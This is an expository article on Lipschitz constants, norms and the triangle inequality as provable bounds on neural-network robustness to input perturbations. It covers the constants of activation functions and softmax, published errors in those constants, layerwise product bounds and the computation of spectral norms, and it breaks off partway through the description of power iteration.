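# Lipschitz constants and the triangle inequality as bounds on how far a neural network's output can move

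## Distances, Lipschitz constants and the question they answer

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. The triangle inequality is the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the route through a third. Both come from elementary mathematical analysis. Since about 2013, researchers have used them to prove limits on how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes slightly.

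Here a neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Adding a perturbation δ of size at most ε changes the input from x to x + δ. The perturbation may be sensor noise, or an attacker may have chosen it to do the most damage. The question is how far the output f(x + δ) can lie from f(x). The prediction will often stay the same if the scores can move only slightly. If they can move a lot, a change too slight to see might flip the prediction. An input that someone has altered slightly so that the network gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

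### Norms and distances

The question has a definite answer only once "size" and "how far" are defined. A norm gives every vector a length. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, list the three properties that make a measure of length a norm. Only the zero vector has length zero, multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|, and lengths satisfy the triangle inequality, ‖u + v‖ ≤ ‖u‖ + ‖v‖. The distance between two points is the norm of their difference.

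Most work on neural networks uses one of two norms. The Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates. For example, the points p = (1, 2) and q = (4, 6) differ by 3 in the first coordinate and 4 in the second, so their ℓ2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 and their ℓ∞ distance is 4. A detour through r = (4, 2) has legs of length 3 and 4 in either norm, for a total of 7, which is longer than both direct distances. A path through a point on the line segment between p and q is exactly as long as the direct distance.

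The triangle inequality also has a reverse form, |‖u‖ − ‖v‖| ≤ ‖u − v‖, so the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Writing u as (u − v) + v gives ‖u‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + ‖v‖, and exchanging u and v gives the matching bound on ‖v‖. For u = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the ℓ2 lengths are 5 and 1, which differ by 4, while the vectors are about 4.24 apart. In ℓ∞ the lengths are 4 and 1 and the distance is 3, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The reverse form gives a lower bound on the length of a perturbed vector. If an output vector has length 5 and a perturbation moves it by at most 1, its new length is at least 4.

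The choice of norm determines which perturbations a guarantee covers. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, raising all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in the ℓ2 norm. A guarantee against all ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.1 therefore doesn't cover most ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.1. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Wasserstein metric as an alternative to these norms and describes the choice of an adequate metric as an open problem.

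### The Lipschitz constant

A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the number L if

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. It equals the largest value that the ratio of output distance to input distance can reach or approach. Setting y = x + δ shows that the output moves by at most Lε, which answers the opening question. With a constant of 3 and a perturbation of size 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.3.

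The absolute value |t| has Lipschitz constant 1, by the reverse triangle inequality. The function √|t| is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant. Moving from 0 to h changes its output by √h, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/√h, which is 10 at h = 0.01 and 1,000 at h = 0.000001. Continuity alone therefore does not bound this ratio. Zhou and colleagues use both functions as examples.

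The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, he first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, and about a decade later used the condition to establish when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Without the condition, an equation can have more than one. The square root violates it at zero, and the equation y′ = √|y| with y(0) = 0 has both y = 0 and y = t²/4 as solutions for t ≥ 0.

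The condition so far covers all pairs of inputs, so its constant is global. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs inside a stated region. For the function t², the distance between the outputs at s and t is |t + s| times the distance between the inputs, so the local constant is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 22 on the interval from 9 to 11, and no global constant exists. Bounding the effect of perturbations to one input x requires only the local constant on a ball around x, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that such a constant is enough to rule out nearby adversarial examples.

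A Lipschitz bound is any number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. For |t|, the numbers 1, 2 and 50 are all Lipschitz bounds, but only 1 is the constant. Nearly all practical guarantees use bounds because the exact constant of a large network is usually too hard to compute. Zhou and colleagues explain that a bound far above the true constant produces false alarms, while a number below it produces false reassurance, which is worse. If the true constant is 10 and an analyst reports 4, users will expect a perturbation of size 0.1 to move the output by no more than 0.4, when it can move it by 1.

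### Slopes, and what happens at the kinks

Checking every pair of inputs is impossible, so most methods work with derivatives. The Jacobian J(x) of a function f is the matrix of its partial derivatives at x. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + J(x)δ. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it multiplies the length of any vector, so ‖J(x)‖ measures how strongly f can amplify a very small perturbation at x.

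On a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian over the region. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state this for differentiable functions with a single output in their systematic review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If the largest norm is M and we divide the segment from x to y into many tiny steps, each step moves the output by at most about M times the step's length. By the triangle inequality, the total movement is at most the sum, M‖x − y‖, so M is a Lipschitz bound. No smaller bound holds, because a tiny step from a point where the norm is close to M, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, moves the output by close to M times the step's length.

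The region must be convex for the largest slope on it to give the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function equals 0 between 0 and 1, rises to 1 at t = 1.1, and stays there until t = 2. On the region containing only the two flat stretches, the slope is zero everywhere, but the Lipschitz constant is 10 because the outputs at 1 and 1.1 differ by 1. This problem doesn't arise in the usual cases, since balls, boxes and the whole input space are all convex.

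A second complication is that many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which has a kink at zero and so no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis prove a version of the result that covers such functions, including those with several outputs. They rely on Rademacher's theorem, which states that a Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of zero volume. In a ReLU network, the exceptions lie on the boundaries between regions where the network is linear. Crossing a boundary covers no distance, so all the movement of the output accumulates inside the linear regions. At a boundary, Jordan and Dimakis replace the missing Jacobian with the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians in the adjoining regions. By the triangle inequality, an average cannot have a larger norm than the largest of the matrices averaged, so the kinks never raise the maximum. *LipBaB* (2021),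 which presents an algorithm for computing exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks, concludes that the non-differentiable points can be left out of the calculation.

Software can compute the wrong slope when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. The library PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU there to 0. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), which equals t for every t. PyTorch then computes a slope of 2 at zero, where the true slope is 1. They also prove that such errors occur only in a negligible set of networks, those with exceptional coincidences among their weights.

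### Why a gradient at one point guarantees nothing

The theorem requires the maximum Jacobian norm over the entire region. Computing the Jacobian at a single input is fast, but the largest norm found at x, or at a few hundred points near x, can be smaller than that maximum and so underestimate the local Lipschitz constant.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple construction that makes sampling fail. It targets CLEVER, a method that estimates the local Lipschitz constant by extrapolating from gradients at random points. The construction places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, so that each input coordinate is rounded to one of 255 levels per unit interval. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, which have no width, so the gradient at a random point is zero with probability one. By CLEVER's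 estimate the combined network is perfectly stable, although it is about as fragile as before.

A staircase function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a thousandth of the step, its slope is 1,000, and fifty random values of a single coordinate will all miss the ramps about 95% of the time. Narrower ramps are steeper and even easier to miss. Goodfellow cautions that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound," since random samples can miss the steepest slopes.

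Estimates from sampling can be far off on ordinary trained networks as well as on the artificial staircase. Jordan and Dimakis compared such estimates with exact values on networks small enough for an exact calculation. The largest gradient in a random sample was about 42% below the true local constant on networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and about 33% below it on networks for a synthetic task. CLEVER was 37% too low on the digits and 28% too high on the synthetic task, so a user could not correct for its error in a consistent direction.

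### A network as a chain of maps

A proof is possible because a network has a known structure. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ such as ReLU to every coordinate, giving σ(Wz + b). The final layer often omits the activation. After training, the weights and biases are fixed numbers that anyone with access to the network can inspect.

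The linear part of a layer is easy to analyse. For two inputs z and z′, the bias cancels:

(Wz + b) − (Wz′ + b) = W(z − z′).

The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For Euclidean length, this factor is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. In two dimensions, the matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The matrix that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) has singular values of about 1.618 and 0.618, so its ℓ2 constant is about 1.618. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same matrix has constant 2, since it sends (1, 1) to (2, 1) and stretches no vector by a larger factor. Convolutions, the sliding filters of image networks, are also linear maps, and Luo and colleagues apply the same rule to them.

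ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, and multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Unlike a sampled gradient, this bound holds for every pair of inputs, including untested ones.

### Guarantees and tests

The idea of bounding the Lipschitz constants of deep networks came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made adversarial examples widely known. It showed that perturbations too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers err. This was surprising because one would expect a classifier that generalises well to give the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of a training image. Looking for an explanation, Szegedy and colleagues treated the network as a composition of layers and computed a bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet,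 a well-known image classifier. They found large bounds, but noted that these do not prove a network is fragile, since the true constant may be much smaller. They added that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples nearby.

Most evaluations of robustness instead test the network. Random noise is a poor test of the worst case because, as Brau and colleagues point out, small adversarial perturbations are easy to compute but rarely turn up by chance. Researchers therefore run attack algorithms, which search for a perturbation that changes the prediction. A successful attack proves that the network can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the search was poor. Brau and colleagues describe many defences that withstood the attacks available at the time but later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on the worst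 perturbations they can find, has the same weakness. Its search is approximate, so it reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

Brau and colleagues also distinguish between whether a network is hard to fool and whether anyone can prove it, since a network can be hard to fool in practice even when nobody has a way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary, so proofs are trivial, but they cover only tiny perturbations if the boundary runs close to the data. Small Lipschitz bounds are valuable because they supply a proof, but the size of the perturbations it covers also depends on the network's scores.

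Attacks and Lipschitz bounds give upper and lower limits, respectively, on the same unknown quantity, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. Suppose the best available attack succeeds at distance 0.5, and a Lipschitz bound rules out any change of prediction below 0.1. The true value then lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A better attack could lower the upper limit, perhaps to 0.2, but no attack can bring it below 0.1 as long as the bound is correct and rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic do not invalidate it. To guard against such errors, Zhou and colleagues calculate with intervals, rounding outward at every step.

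## Lipschitz constants of activation functions

A Lipschitz bound for a whole network also needs the constants of the activation functions between its linear steps. Most of these constants take only a line or two of calculus to derive, but published papers have got several of them wrong.

Most activation functions act on one number at a time. Because the real line is convex, the Lipschitz constant L of such a function σ is the smallest number that its absolute slope never exceeds. A layer applies σ to every coordinate of a vector, and this map also has Lipschitz constant L in any ℓp norm. (The ℓp norm raises the coordinates' absolute values to the power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. Euclidean length is the case p = 2, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows.) Each output coordinate moves at most L times as far as the matching input coordinate. Increasing a coordinate's absolute value never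 decreases an ℓp norm, so the whole output moves at most L times as far as the whole input. No smaller constant works, because a perturbation may move only one coordinate, in the region where σ is steepest.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, express the same fact in matrix form. The Jacobian of a coordinatewise activation is a diagonal matrix of slopes, and applying such a matrix to a vector multiplies the vector's norm, in any ℓp norm, by at most the matrix's largest absolute entry.

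### Functions of one number

ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. For two inputs on opposite sides of zero, the ratio of output change to input change is between 0 and 1. For example, when the input moves from −1 to 3, it changes by 4 and the output changes by 3, a ratio of 0.75.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Its slope, 1 − tanh²(t), reaches its maximum of 1 at t = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1.

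The sigmoid, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Its derivative is e^(−t)/(1 + e^(−t))², which equals s(t)(1 − s(t)). These two factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when both are 1/2, which happens at t = 0. The largest slope is therefore 1/4, and this is the Lipschitz constant. It agrees with the constant of 1 for tanh, since tanh(t) = 2s(2t) − 1 and the two factors of 2 multiply the largest slope by 4.

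Many newer networks use GELU or Swish, smooth relatives of ReLU whose constants are larger than 1. GELU multiplies t by Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal random variable falls below t. Its slope is Φ(t) + tφ(t), where φ is the density of that variable. The slope rises above 1 before falling back toward 1 for large t. Luo and colleagues differentiate the slope to get φ(t)(2 − t²), which shows that it peaks at t = √2, with a value of about 1.129. Swish is t·s(t), where s is the sigmoid, and its slope peaks at about 1.0998, near t = 2.40. For both functions the slope at −t is 1 minus the slope at t, so it is negative at −t wherever it exceeds 1 at t, and the function falls slightly before it rises. The small excess over 1 compounds across layers, so twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3 to a product of constants.

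The table also includes softplus, whose derivative is the sigmoid, and two variants of ReLU. Leaky ReLU replaces the flat half of ReLU with a line of small slope α, and ELU replaces it with an exponential curve.

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Steepest at | Range of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | 1 | t > 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Leaky ReLU (0 < α < 1) | max(αt, t) | 1 | t > 0 | α to 1 |
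| ELU (0 < α ≤ 1) | t if t > 0, otherwise α(e^t − 1) | 1 | t > 0 | 0 to 1 |
| tanh | tanh(t) | 1 | t = 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | 1/4 | t = 0 | 0 to 1/4 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^t) | 1 | approached as t grows | 0 to 1 |
| Swish | t·s(t) | about 1.10 | t ≈ 2.40 | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| GELU | t·Φ(t) | about 1.13 | t ≈ 1.41 | −0.13 to 1.13 |

### Softmax

Softmax acts on a whole list of numbers at once. It turns scores z into probabilities p, with p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Classifiers often apply it to their final scores, and self-attention layers apply it internally. Raising one score raises the probability of that class and lowers all the others, so the Jacobian is not diagonal. Its diagonal entries are p_i(1 − p_i) and its other entries are −p_i p_j, which in matrix form is

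J = diag(p) − pp^T.

This matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its spectral norm is the largest value of v^T J v over all vectors v of length 1. Multiplying out gives

v^T J v = Σ p_i v_i² − (Σ p_i v_i)²,

which is the variance of a random variable that takes the value v_i with probability p_i. Luo and colleagues use this to find the constant. A random variable that stays within an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4. In a vector of length 1, the largest and smallest coordinates differ by at most √2, as they do in (1/√2, −1/√2). The variance is therefore at most 2/4, and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of softmax is at most 1/2.

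Softmax reaches its Lipschitz constant of 1/2 even with two classes. At p = (1/2, 1/2), its Jacobian has 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so it maps (1, −1) to (1/2, −1/2), which is half as long.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm. In ℓ∞, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values along a row. The absolute values in row i of J sum to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. The ℓ1 norm uses columns instead of rows and gives the same value because J is symmetric, and an interpolation inequality extends the bound to every ℓp norm in between. With three or more classes, the ratio of output distance to input distance in the Euclidean norm can approach 1/2 but never reach it, because that would require probabilities of exactly (1/2, 1/2, 0, …) and softmax never outputs an exact zero. With ten scores, two at 0 and eight at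 −20, Nair found a ratio of about 0.49999995. Ratios near 1/2 also occur in real models. In GPT-2, an early language model, small random changes to the scores entering softmax gave ratios of up to 0.4999.

Some systems multiply the scores by a number λ before applying softmax, to make the probabilities more or less concentrated. The Lipschitz constant is then λ/2, so λ = 4 gives a constant of 2.

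### Published constants that were wrong

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, listed the sigmoid among functions with a Lipschitz constant "equal to 1", and Gouk and colleagues (2021) used 1 for softmax. Luo and colleagues corrected both figures in their review (2026) and checked the corrected values with a numerical search for the steepest slope. Nair had already published the corrected softmax value, and names nine papers that assume the softmax constant is 1.

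Since 1 is a valid Lipschitz bound for both the sigmoid and softmax, guarantees that use it still hold, but they are weaker than necessary. In a network with five sigmoid layers, the activations contribute (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024 to the product of constants. If the weight matrices contribute 2,048, the bound for the network is 2, but using 1 for each sigmoid raises it to 2,048. Softmax usually appears only once in a simple classifier, so using 1 there doubles the bound. Sigmoid networks are not inherently steadier than others, because the function s(4t) has constant 1, so training can cancel the benefit by making the weights four times as large.

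Other published constants are too small. Nair mentions a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues that gives 1/4 for softmax, but the two-class example above shows that the constant is larger.

The same kind of error can occur with max pooling, a common step in image networks that slides a small window across an array and keeps the largest value at each position. Scaman and Virmaux give it constant 1 too. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, show that for Euclidean distance this holds only if the windows do not overlap. If they do, one pixel can be the largest value in several windows, so changing it can change several outputs. When a pixel can lie in up to n windows, the constant is √n. With 3 by 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, a pixel can lie in up to four windows, so the constant is 2. Raising a bright pixel by 0.1 can then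 raise four outputs by 0.1 each, a Euclidean change of 0.2. Three such layers contribute a factor of 8, and a calculation that uses 1 for each may give a number below the network's true constant. In the ℓ∞ norm the constant is 1 with or without overlap, because a window's maximum cannot change by more than the pixel in it that changes most.

### What one number leaves out

The Lipschitz constant of an activation function describes only its steepest point. For the sigmoid, this is the slope of 1/4 at zero. At t = 5 the slope is about 0.0066, roughly 38 times smaller. A neuron whose input stays near 5 is saturated and passes on very little of any perturbation, but a bound that uses the global constant still multiplies the perturbation by 1/4.

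Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give an extreme case with two ReLU neurons in a row, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the two neurons' Lipschitz constants is a million. But y is never negative, so z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant from x to z is 0.

Knowing the range of a neuron's inputs can tighten the bound. Suppose the input to a ReLU is −3 and perturbations can raise it to at most 1. Moving the input from −3 to 1 changes it by 4 but raises the output only from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/4. Avant and Morgansen prove that this ratio, measured from a fixed starting input, is largest at the top of the range, and they use that largest value in place of the ReLU's global Lipschitz constant of 1. If the top of the range is below zero, the ratio is 0.

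The Lipschitz constant of an activation function σ also ignores the sign of its slope, which matters when a network subtracts one neuron from another. Kuang and colleagues consider f(t) = σ(μt) − σ(λt) with μ > λ > 0. With μ = 3 and λ = 2, the slope of f is 3σ′(3t) − 2σ′(2t). If we know only that σ′ lies between −1 and 1, the two terms may reinforce each other, and the best bound on the Lipschitz constant of f is 5. If σ′ lies between 0 and 1, the slope of f lies between −2 and 3, so the bound falls to 3. For σ(t) = t, we get f(t) = t, so the true constant is 1.

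Slope restriction is the finer description that keeps this information. A function σ is slope-restricted to the interval from α to β if

α ≤ (σ(u) − σ(v)) / (u − v) ≤ β for all u ≠ v,

the form that *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) uses. The last column of the table gives the interval for each activation. Kuang and colleagues trace the idea to control theory, where engineers wanted to know which nonlinear feedback laws keep a linear system stable.

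For calculations it helps to remove the fraction. Write Δ for u − v and Δσ for σ(u) − σ(v). The condition is then equivalent to

(Δσ − αΔ)(Δσ − βΔ) ≤ 0,

because the ratio Δσ/Δ lies between α and β exactly when the two factors have opposite signs or one of them is zero. For the interval from 0 to 1, this becomes (Δσ)² ≤ Δσ·Δ. The left side is never negative, so the output cannot move in the opposite direction to the input, and dividing by |Δσ| shows that it cannot move further than the input either. ReLU with u = 2 and v = −1 gives 4 ≤ 6. The function −t also has Lipschitz constant 1, but for the same inputs it gives 9 ≤ −9, so it fails the test.

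Each neuron in a layer satisfies its own inequality. Multiplying each one by a non-negative weight and adding them up gives a single inequality for the layer, which *LipKernel* (2024) writes in matrix form. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, to find the values of these weights that give the smallest bound.

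The right slope interval depends on the activation function. *ECLipsE* (2024) and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) both use 0 to 1 for the sigmoid, which is valid but four times as wide as necessary. The same interval would be invalid for GELU, whose slopes range from −0.13 to 1.13.

### Activations that preserve length

ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, so it erases any movement among them, and a later layer with constant 1 cannot restore it. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, studied networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and coordinatewise activations that never decrease and have constant 1. They proved that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient, so every layer must preserve its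 length, and a ReLU layer does so only where every neuron that affects the output has a positive input. These networks therefore cannot represent even |t|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

The absolute value itself works as an activation. It too has constant 1, and it preserves the length of any step in which no coordinate changes sign. Its slope is negative for negative inputs, so the theorem does not apply to it.

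Anil and colleagues propose GroupSort, which divides a vector's coordinates into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it outputs the larger member of each pair followed by the smaller. Near any point without tied coordinates, a small step does not change their order, so GroupSort rearranges them in the same way before and after the step. Its Jacobian there is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column, and rearranging coordinates changes no ℓp norm. Ties produce kinks, which cannot raise the Lipschitz constant, so the constant is 1. Larger steps can shrink. For example, MaxMin sends (3, 5) and (4, 1), which are about 4.12 apart, to (5, 3) and (4, 1), which are about 2.24 apart.

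MaxMin is related to ReLU and the absolute value. Applied to the pair (t, 0), it returns max(t, 0), which is ReLU, and min(t, 0), which ReLU discards. Applied to any pair (a, b), it keeps the sum a + b and replaces the difference a − b with its absolute value, which folds the plane along the line a = b. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes the Householder activation, which allows other folds. It takes a vector v of length 1, leaves an input z unchanged if v·z is positive, and otherwise reflects it to z − 2(v·z)v. Reflection preserves Euclidean length and the two rules agree where v·z = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is also 1. MaxMin is the case v = (1, −1)/√2.

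Slope restriction does not apply to these functions because each output depends on several inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives different quadratic inequalities for GroupSort from its Lipschitz constant of 1 and the fact that sorting preserves each group's sum.

Kuang and colleagues instead replace each coordinate t with two outputs, cos t and sin t. Their slopes are −sin t and cos t, and since sin²t + cos²t = 1, a very small step keeps its Euclidean length at every t. The activation wraps the number line around a circle of radius 1. The distance between two outputs is the length of the chord between them, which is never longer than the arc, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Distant inputs can still have the same output, as 0 and 2π do. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because sin(t + b) = sin b · cos t + cos b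 · sin t, and the next weight matrix can supply the factors sin b and cos b. Unlike the constant for sorting, this one depends on the choice of norm. In ℓ1, which adds up absolute values, a small step at t = π/4 grows by a factor of √2.

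## Multiplying constants through the layers

If f has Lipschitz constant L_f and g has Lipschitz constant L_g, applying f and then g gives a function whose constant is at most L_g L_f. The proof uses the definition once for each function:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖.

The rule holds in any norm, provided that the same norm measures the outputs of f and the inputs of g.

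### From one layer to the whole network

In a layer σ(Wz + b), the bias cancels when we subtract the values of Wz + b at two inputs, so the linear step has constant ‖W‖. The activation σ multiplies the size of that difference by at most its own constant, L_σ, so the layer's constant is at most L_σ‖W‖.

The output of one layer is the input of the next, so we can repeat the argument until we reach the end of the network. For K layers this gives the product bound:

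L ≤ L_σ1‖W₁‖ · L_σ2‖W₂‖ · … · L_σK‖W_K‖.

A final layer without an activation contributes only its matrix norm. With ReLU, every activation constant is 1, so the bound is the product of the matrix norms. For networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the bound includes sums as well as products.

The bound can be worked out by hand for a small classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two class scores. Let f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The biases are zero, but other biases would give the same bound.

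To find the spectral norm of W₁, we multiply its transpose by W₁, which gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 5). Its eigenvalues are (7 ± √13)/2, or about 5.303 and 1.697. The singular values of W₁ are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 2.303 and 1.303, so the spectral norm is about 2.303. The matrix W₂ sends (1, −1) to (2, −2) and sends (1, 1) to zero, so its singular values are 2 and 0. The product bound in the ℓ2 norm is about 2.303 × 2 = 4.606.

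The table follows the input (2, 1) and a copy with its second coordinate raised by 0.1. Distances are Euclidean.

| Stage | Original | Perturbed | Distance | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | (2, 1.1) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After W₁ | (4, −1) | (4.2, −0.9) | 0.224 | 0.230 |
| After ReLU | (4, 0) | (4.2, 0) | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| After W₂ | (4, −4) | (4.2, −4.2) | 0.283 | 0.461 |

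This perturbation points almost in the direction that W₁ stretches most, so the movement after W₁ nearly reaches the first bound. ReLU then removes the movement of the second neuron, and W₂ stretches what is left by only √2. The product bound doesn't account for either effect because it uses only how far the vector may have moved, not the direction.

A still cruder bound uses only the dimensions of the weight matrices and a limit M on the absolute value of their entries. A matrix with r rows and c columns then has a spectral norm of at most M√(rc). Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, multiply these estimates through a ReLU network with one output. Each hidden layer's width appears in two neighbouring matrices, so the square roots combine, and the bound is M raised to the number of matrices, times the square root of the input dimension, times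 the product of the hidden layers' widths. With 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and no weight above 0.1 in absolute value, the bound is 0.1² × 28 × 100 = 28. A second hidden layer of 100 neurons raises it to 280. For a fixed M and fixed width, each added layer multiplies the bound by the same factor, so the bound is exponential in depth.

Rahaman and colleagues used the product bound to help explain why networks learn slowly varying patterns first. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of sine waves, and it fitted the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fast waves were larger. A network needs steep slopes to follow a fast wave, but the size of its weights limits its Lipschitz constant, and training increases the weights only gradually. In the experiment, the spectral norms of the weight matrices rose as the network fitted the faster waves.

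### The bound for the largest coordinate

In the ℓ∞ norm, the constant of a matrix is easier to find. If every coordinate of δ is at most ε in absolute value, the triangle inequality bounds coordinate i of Wδ:

|Σ_j w_ij δ_j| ≤ Σ_j |w_ij| |δ_j| ≤ ε Σ_j |w_ij|.

The last sum adds up the absolute values in row i. Choosing each δ_j to be ε or −ε, with the same sign as w_ij, turns both inequalities into equalities. This proves the rule used earlier for softmax, that the ℓ∞ norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. For W₁ the row sums are 3 and 2, and for W₂ both are 2, so the ℓ∞ product bound for the two-neuron classifier is 3 × 2 = 6. Changing each input by up to 0.1 therefore changes each score by at most 0.6.

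Xu and Mannor (2010) proved a version of this bound in *Robustness and Generalization*, three years before researchers applied such bounds to adversarial examples. They wanted to limit the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, which required showing that similar inputs lead to similar losses. They assumed that the absolute weights entering any neuron add up to at most α and that the activation has Lipschitz constant β. A network with d layers then has an ℓ∞ constant of at most α^d β^d. The number of neurons does not appear in the formula, although adding neurons can increase α by increasing the row sums. A single α must cover every layer, so the formula gives 3² = 9 for the two matrices above, while using each matrix's own maximum row sum gives 6.

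Pintore and Després state the product bound for every ℓp norm. They point out that the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms of a matrix depend only on the absolute values of its entries, while the spectral norm also depends on their signs. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, and changing the −1 to 1 raises it to 2. The ℓ∞ norm is 2 in both cases.

### Converting between norms

The ℓ2 bound of 4.606 is not tighter than the ℓ∞ bound of 6 merely because the number is smaller. The two bounds measure both the perturbation and the output differently. For a vector v with n coordinates,

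‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞.

The right-hand inequality is an equality when all coordinates have the same absolute value. Suppose a function with n inputs and m outputs has a Lipschitz bound L₂ in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε has Euclidean length at most √n ε, so the output moves a Euclidean distance of at most √n L₂ε. No single output coordinate can move further than that, so √n L₂ is a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm. By the same reasoning, an ℓ∞ bound L∞ gives an ℓ2 bound of √m L∞.

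For the two-neuron classifier, both factors are √2. Converting 4.606 gives an ℓ∞ bound of 6.51, which is worse than the 6 obtained from row sums. Converting 6 gives an ℓ2 bound of 8.49, which is much worse than 4.606. Calculating a bound directly in the norm that describes the perturbations of interest is better than converting one. The loss from converting grows with the dimension. For a 784-pixel image, converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies the bound by 28.

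### Computing a spectral norm

Row sums take one pass through the matrix, but the spectral norm takes more work. A full singular value decomposition finds all the singular values, at a cost that grows with the cube of the matrix's size. Since only the largest one matters here, most software uses power iteration, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 1929 paper by Richard von Mises and Hilda Pollaczek-Geiringer. The method has four steps:

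1. Choose a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1, giving u.
3. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1, giving a new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then report the length of Wv.

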